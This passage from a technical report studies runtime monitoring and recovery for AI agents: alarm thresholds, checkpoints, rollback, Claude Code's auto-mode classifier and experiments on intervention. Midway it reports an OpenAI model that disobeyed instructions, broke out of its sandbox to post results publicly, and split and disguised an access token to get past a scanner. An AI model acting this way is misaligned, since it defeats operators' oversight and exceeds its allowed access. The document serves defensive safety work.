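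The two designs also differ on what to do when information is missing. In Tallam's, an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. When events reach MI9 too late to be put in order, it may miss a violation but won't report a false one, because Wang and colleagues think a mistaken halt is often the worse error. That judgment is probably right when an agent is reading a file but wrong when it is making a payment, so it seems better to set the default separately for each type of action.

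### Preventing a response from switching on and off

A score close to its limit can cross it repeatedly. Suppose a fault raises the mean score in the worked example to 0.35, and the monitor restricts the agent's tools whenever the score is above that. The restriction would switch on or off about every second step.

With hysteresis, the limit for ending the restriction is lower than the limit for starting it. In this table, the restriction always starts at 0.35:

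| Restriction ends below | Switches per 100 steps while the mean is 0.35 | Average steps until it ends, once the mean is back at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (no hysteresis) | 50 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

A lower limit of 0.25 removes more than 90% of the switching and delays the return to normal by only a fifth of a step. Modgil's trigger for coding agents worked the same way, resetting only below a lower limit. However, hysteresis can end a response only while the agent is producing scores. A paused agent produces none, so a person or a separate check has to end the pause.

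A monitor can also wait for several high scores in a row, as Sidik and colleagues' system did with its load index. This makes false alarms rarer, but the operator then has to lower the limit, or the monitor will miss small problems almost entirely:

| Trigger | Average steps per false alarm | (a) Small lasting shift, average delay | (b) Large jump, average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 0.35 | 741 | 44 | 1.0 |
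| Three in a row above 0.35 | about 400 million | about 87,000 | 3.1 |
| Three in a row above 0.26 | about 740 | 21 | 3.0 |

With the lower limit, the rule accumulates evidence in a simple way and halves the delay on (a), though the CUSUM needs only 10 steps. These figures assume independent scores, so false alarms will be more frequent if high scores cluster in healthy runs.

A cooling-off period suppresses new alarms for a set number of steps after each alarm. In problem (b), a 20-step period would reduce the fixed limit's alarms over 200 steps from about 195 to 10. But a worse fault could begin during that period, so the monitor should suppress only repeat alarms at the same stage and still let more serious ones through.

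### Undoing an action, restoring a checkpoint, reverting a version

Operators use "rollback" for several different repairs. The smallest is to undo the agent's last action, which requires a record of the previous state or an operation that reverses the change. Version control keeps such a record for files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent can edit files inside a project without a safety check because users can review the edits through version control. Undoing one action helps only if that action was the problem. An agent acting on a false belief it picked up twenty steps earlier will probably repeat the mistake.

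Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier saved state. A checkpoint should include both the agent's context (its conversation and notes) and its environment, such as its files. If the system restores only the context, the agent may have no record of an invoice it has already created, and could create another. If the system restores only the files, any false belief the agent has formed stays in its context.

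The checkpoint must also predate the problem, which can begin well before the alarm. If the system saves a checkpoint every 25 steps and a CUSUM takes ten steps to detect problem (a), there is a 40% chance that the newest checkpoint already contains the problem. With a fixed limit of 0.35, which takes 44 steps on average, that chance is 77%, and there is a 43% chance that the previous checkpoint contains it too. The operator therefore needs to keep several checkpoints and estimate when the problem started, for example from the step at which the CUSUM was last zero.

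Reverting an agent to an earlier version restores a previous model, prompt or set of tools. This makes sense when a monitor detects a change across many runs after an update. It affects future runs but doesn't repair what the agent has already done, and bad information may remain in its long-term memory. The monitor also has to go back to the reference for the earlier version.

Sometimes an operator can't return to an earlier version because an outside provider controls the model. In that case, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent as soon as the provider releases a new version, discard the old reference and let the agent return only after a new validation. They allow no exceptions in the two most critical tiers. This is safe, but every release would interrupt the agents in those tiers, even if it changed nothing important.

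### Effects that remain after a rollback

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending a message that someone has read. The operator can only take a compensating action, which offsets some of the harm, such as a refund, a correction or the cancellation of a leaked access key. A refund may depend on the recipient's cooperation, and cancelling a key doesn't affect data that someone has already used it to copy.

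OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the submission.

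OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model. An alarm raised only after the model had posted would have come too late to keep the result private. An alarm in the hour before, when the model was already looking for a way out of the sandbox, could have prevented the leak.

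### Checking irreversible actions before they run

For an irreversible action, the only reliable safeguard is therefore a check that finishes before the action starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode blocks many such actions by default, including deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting shared code history, changing a production system, destroying files that existed before the session and sending sensitive data outside. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the software also looks up what the user would lose and passes this to the classifier.

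A user can approve a blocked action in conversation, but has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the code branch it would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

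The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about the blocked actions and lets most of the harmless ones through, which reduces false blocks to 0.4%. But it also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true rate after both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

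### From blocked actions to a pause

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false block usually leads to only one retry. Auto mode pauses and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic doesn't let users change these numbers. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. The session count resets only when reaching 20 caused the pause.

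Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent keeps trying to cross the same boundary. The total count of blocks also catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones. If false blocks were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, it would take 5,000 actions on average to reach 20 blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen. In practice, a retry often resembles the action before it. If each retry after a false block had a 50% chance of another block, three in a row would occur about once per 1,000 actions. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

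Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get past the classifier. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each miss were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for an agent that repeats the same command and could be higher for one that tries new approaches.

Some runs have no user to ask. Anthropic originally ended these runs when the agent reached either count. Under the current rules, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a long job to a few false blocks, but it removes the final stage of the response, which was ending the run. An operator who wants the run to stop at that point has to build the stop separately.

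When there is a user, a pause helps only if they read the request carefully. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks, replacing one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the decline during sessions is a strong reason to keep pauses rare, because each unnecessary pause probably makes users less likely to notice a dangerous request.

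### Pausing and restoring a whole model

After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model that had left its sandbox. In another of these incidents, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. Checks on single actions are still necessary, but a persistent agent can learn to avoid them.

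OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. The model may also behave differently in a replay. Since the same incidents guided the new tests, the result is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch other kinds of problems.

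OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out. Because only luck prevented harm, a severity scale for choosing a response should probably account for what an action could have done.

OpenAI restored only limited internal access, with deliberately cautious safeguards that it has since adjusted to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Starting strict makes sense because users notice false alarms quickly but may never notice what a monitor misses. An operator who adjusts the limits based on user complaints is therefore likely to loosen them too far. Replaying known incidents after each change would reveal some of what the monitor no longer catches.

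## Whether pausing and rolling back improves outcomes

Dubey's rollbacks never made a correct run fail, but the checks that triggered them had raised no false alarms. A monitor that raises false alarms interrupts runs that would have succeeded, and some of those runs then fail, so even a good alarm can lead to worse results.

### Accurate predictions, worse results

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that estimates at each step how likely the run is to fail. On new tasks, it separated failing runs from successful ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94.

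When the probability passed 0.6, the system intervened, up to three times per run. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. Each version ran with both raw and recalibrated probabilities, making four variants. The tests covered three agents on HotPotQA, ALFWorld and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants.

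| Benchmark and agent | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, worst to best variant | Change with the best variant, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −3.3 |
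| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | +0.5 |

MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance. The other losses on GAIA could be due to chance, since the benchmark had only 30 tasks. The evidence for a benefit is weak. The gain of 2.8 points has a p-value of 0.014, but if that is the uncorrected value, correcting for the four variants raises it to 0.056.

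Changing the limit didn't help either. For Qwen on HotPotQA, six limits from 0.4 to 0.9 gave success rates between 43% and 54%, compared with 57% without intervention. The best limit, 0.7, fell three points short, which could be chance, because the success rate at 0.6 differed by more than that between this test (51%) and the main experiment (54.7%). But all six limits did worse than no intervention. Intervening at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, so the critic's choice of when to intervene added little.

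### The condition for a gain

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when

p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervention rescued 12% of the tasks the agent would have failed (r) and broke 56% of those it would have completed (d). At these rates, intervention helps only if the agent would fail more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of tasks without it. The agent failed 89%, so the formula gives a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which matches the gain observed in the pilot.

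The disruption rate, d, is estimated from very few runs. The percentages are consistent with 150 runs and 16 successes, 9 of which the intervention disrupted. If those runs were independent, the true d could be from 30% to 80%, which puts the required failure rate between 71% and 87%. On all 202 tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time, more often than in the pilot, and the pilot's rates would predict a gain of about 8 points. The actual gain was 1.1 to 2.8 points, in the predicted direction but much smaller.

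The condition is a matter of arithmetic, so it always holds when p, r and d come from the same runs. It can predict the results of other runs only if r and d stay the same in them. For GLM, Vasudev and colleagues report pooled rates of 25% for r and 15% for d across HotPotQA and GAIA. At those rates, GLM would have gained about 11 points on GAIA, but it lost between 3 and 11. (The underlying counts include 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which doesn't fit the overall losses, so they may count interventions instead of tasks.) An operator should therefore run the pilot on the tasks the agent will do.

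Some recoveries and disruptions also happen by chance, because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. If Qwen had an 11% chance of success on every task and the intervention did nothing, the comparison would still give an r of 11% and a d of 89%. These changes cancel out in the overall success rate, but they make r and d poor measures of the intervention's effect. Running the agent twice without intervention would show how many results change by chance.

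### How much a better alarm could help

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to correction. But their critic raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without intervention, and the system intervened at least three times on 78, so it must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen had solved alone.

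They also calculated the effect of intervening only in runs that were going to fail. Success on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. For MiniMax, a perfect alarm would replace a loss of 25.5 points with a small gain. Better alarms can prevent most of the damage, but the gains stay small because these interventions turn few failing runs into successes.

Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add more, between 6.7 and 11 points. This also assumes perfect judgement, and it would not stop harmful actions, because both runs continue to the end.

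Even a perfect estimate of failure risk doesn't show whether an intervention would work. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this by returning agents to the same point in a run and comparing the results of continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Among ALFWorld states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. A limit on the risk score can't separate these two groups where their scores are the same.

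The same team then trained a controller on the results of intervening. On 300 new tasks, it handed over 35% of runs to GPT-5.4 and succeeded on 45%. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. This is good evidence for training the alarm on what an intervention achieves, though such training requires an environment where developers can replay runs.

### When a failure also does harm

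Vasudev and colleagues measure only whether the agent completes its task, not how much harm a failure causes. Failing a household task in a simulator harms nobody, but an agent that fails at a database migration might delete customer records.

Suppose that every failure without intervention does harm worth nine times the value of the task. Suppose also that a recovery prevents all of that harm, and that a disrupted run fails harmlessly. A recovery is then worth ten tasks and a disruption costs one, so intervention pays when

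p > d / (10r + d).

With the pilot's rates, this is 0.56/1.76, or about 32%, instead of 82%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Failure rate above which intervention pays |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Half of the recovered runs had already done the harm | 46% |
| One in ten disrupted runs does the harm | 47% |
| Half of the disrupted runs do the harm | 72% |
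| Every disrupted run does the harm | 82% |

Disrupted runs are probably harmless if they end without an answer or wait for a person, but if the agent reacts to a warning by trying another approach, it may do as much damage as in any other failure. Disruptions that happen by chance are also ordinary failures, so it would be wrong to treat them as harmless.

Pausing a run permanently can never improve task success, because r is zero, but it can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. If each wrongly stopped run loses one task and each rightly stopped run avoids harm equivalent to losing nine, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of failure after an alarm exceeds 10%. If half the harm has usually happened before the run is stopped, this threshold rises to 18%.

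### Early alarms and repeated interruptions

In all the HotPotQA runs that intervention caused to fail, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo", to a question about Cantonese slang. After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question required. In another, it had the answer immediately but kept searching after the interruptions until it ran out of steps. This was especially common with MiniMax, whose share of HotPotQA runs ending without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

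The best moment to intervene depends on the task. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps, which makes sense for short questions. But on ALFWorld, where most runs fail, allowing rollback only late in the run lowered Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%, while allowing rollback at any step raised it to between 6.9% and 7.9%.

Agents also respond differently to corrections. When the researchers replaced the general warning with an explanation specific to the run, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without intervention. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

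### Causes that survive a rollback

Rollback can't help much if the cause of the problem is still there afterwards. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested such a case with an agent that retrieves passages to answer HotPotQA questions. From step 5 onwards, the search tool used a query from a different question. The monitor compared each passage with what the agent expected and raised an alarm when the average mismatch over three steps passed a limit.

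After an alarm, a controller could switch to another way of retrieving evidence, limit how strongly new passages changed the agent's internal state, and roll that state back. A run counted as recovered when the mismatch fell to 85% of the limit.

| Controller | Episodes in which the monitor detected a problem | Share of those that recovered | Average steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79% | 3% | 4.0 |
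| Without rollback | 100% | 11% | 9.6 |
| Without the limit on new evidence | 100% | 19% | 4.0 |
| Without the switch in retrieval | 78% | 0% | – |

With 120 episodes, 3% is about three recoveries and 11% about thirteen. In the discussion, Or credits rollback with making recovery more frequent, but in these figures recovery was less frequent with rollback. This is probably because rollback brings the agent back to its original question while the tool keeps returning passages about another one. No episode recovered without the switch in retrieval, which was the only response that changed where the evidence came from. Similarly, Dubey's retries failed when a tool was broken.

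The ablation doesn't show that rollback is harmful, though. A run also counts as recovered if the agent adapts to the wrong passages, because the mismatch then falls. The agent without a controller adapted this way and drifted far from its original question. Some of the extra recoveries without rollback may therefore be runs in which the agent had lost track of the task.

### Corrections aimed at the cause

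Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *AgentTether* by diagnosing each failure before retrying. Their system traces which steps of a failed run used the results of earlier ones, looks for the decision where the problem began, and gives the agent written guidance for the next attempt. During the retry, a monitor checks for repeated calls and forgotten corrections, and adds short reminders to the tool results.

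They tested it on customer-service tasks from τ-bench that Qwen3.7-max had failed once, allowing up to three further attempts:

| What the agent received | Failed tasks repaired, all 123 | Banking tasks only, 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 43% | 27% |
| The evaluator's verdict on the result | 39% | 20% |
| Its own reflections on the failure | 45% | 27% |
| Guidance from the diagnosis | 60% | 47% |
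| Guidance and reminders during the run | 69% | 59% |

The diagnosis matters because the mistake often comes well before the failure is visible. In the Banking failures that involved a wrong or missing action, the earliest violation came a median of four required steps before the end. Undoing only the last action, as in *The Intervention Paradox*, would often leave the mistake in place.

The reminders helped because agents gradually stopped following the guidance. Without reminders, agents were still following it in 71% of attempts after five tool calls, and in fewer than half after 13. On Banking, adding reminders repaired 13 of the 44 tasks that failed with guidance alone, so r is 30%. It lost 3 of the 39 that had succeeded, so d is 8%. At these rates, reminders help overall when guidance alone fails on more than 21% of tasks, and it failed on 53%. More reminders weren't better, since the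 13 repaired tasks received an average of 11 each and the 3 lost tasks an average of 29.

However, every task in this test had already failed once, so the results don't include any disruption to runs that would have succeeded at the first attempt. The evaluator also determined when to stop retrying. In real use, a failed first attempt might have changed a customer's account before the repair began.

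Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, tested intervention during a run more directly. Their monitor looks for problems such as loops and unsupported claims, and offers advice drawn from earlier recoveries that match the problem. At 200 points where the monitor triggered an intervention, they made two copies of the run and gave the advice to only one. The copy with advice scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25, and the rest tied. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The main agent was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so a stronger one might benefit less.

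The same system made results worse when it intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help. The average reward on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent earned with no help.

### Where to restart and what to keep

A rollback also has to return to the right point, and the agent needs to remember why it went back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reviewer model to decide whether a run is still promising. If it isn't, the system looks for the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the problem. It restores that state but keeps notes on what the agent learned, separating these from facts that the rollback made untrue.

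On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.9% of tasks without any recovery method. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4% and notes alone to 70.5%, but these increases are small enough to be due to chance. Using both raised it to 76.8%, with about 0.9 rollbacks per task. An older method that rolled back about three times per task solved only 53.5%. The timing of reviews also mattered, as the combined method solved only 69.0% when it reviewed on a fixed schedule.

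*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit on 82 long engineering tasks. The system restores both the agent's context and its files, and adds a summary of the abandoned attempt. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, agents using it solved more tasks than agents that continued from the current state or restarted with notes. The agent chose when to go back, after an evaluator told it which requirement it had failed, so the result is only limited evidence about rollback triggered by a monitor.

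GPT-5.4 did much worse when a separate safety model rejected single actions than when it continued without interruption, although the experiment didn't measure whether those rejections prevented any harm. *AgentRewind* restores only files in the agent's workspace. A run that had sent customer data to the wrong address could therefore be rolled back, finish its task and count as a recovery, even though the rollback prevented none of the harm.
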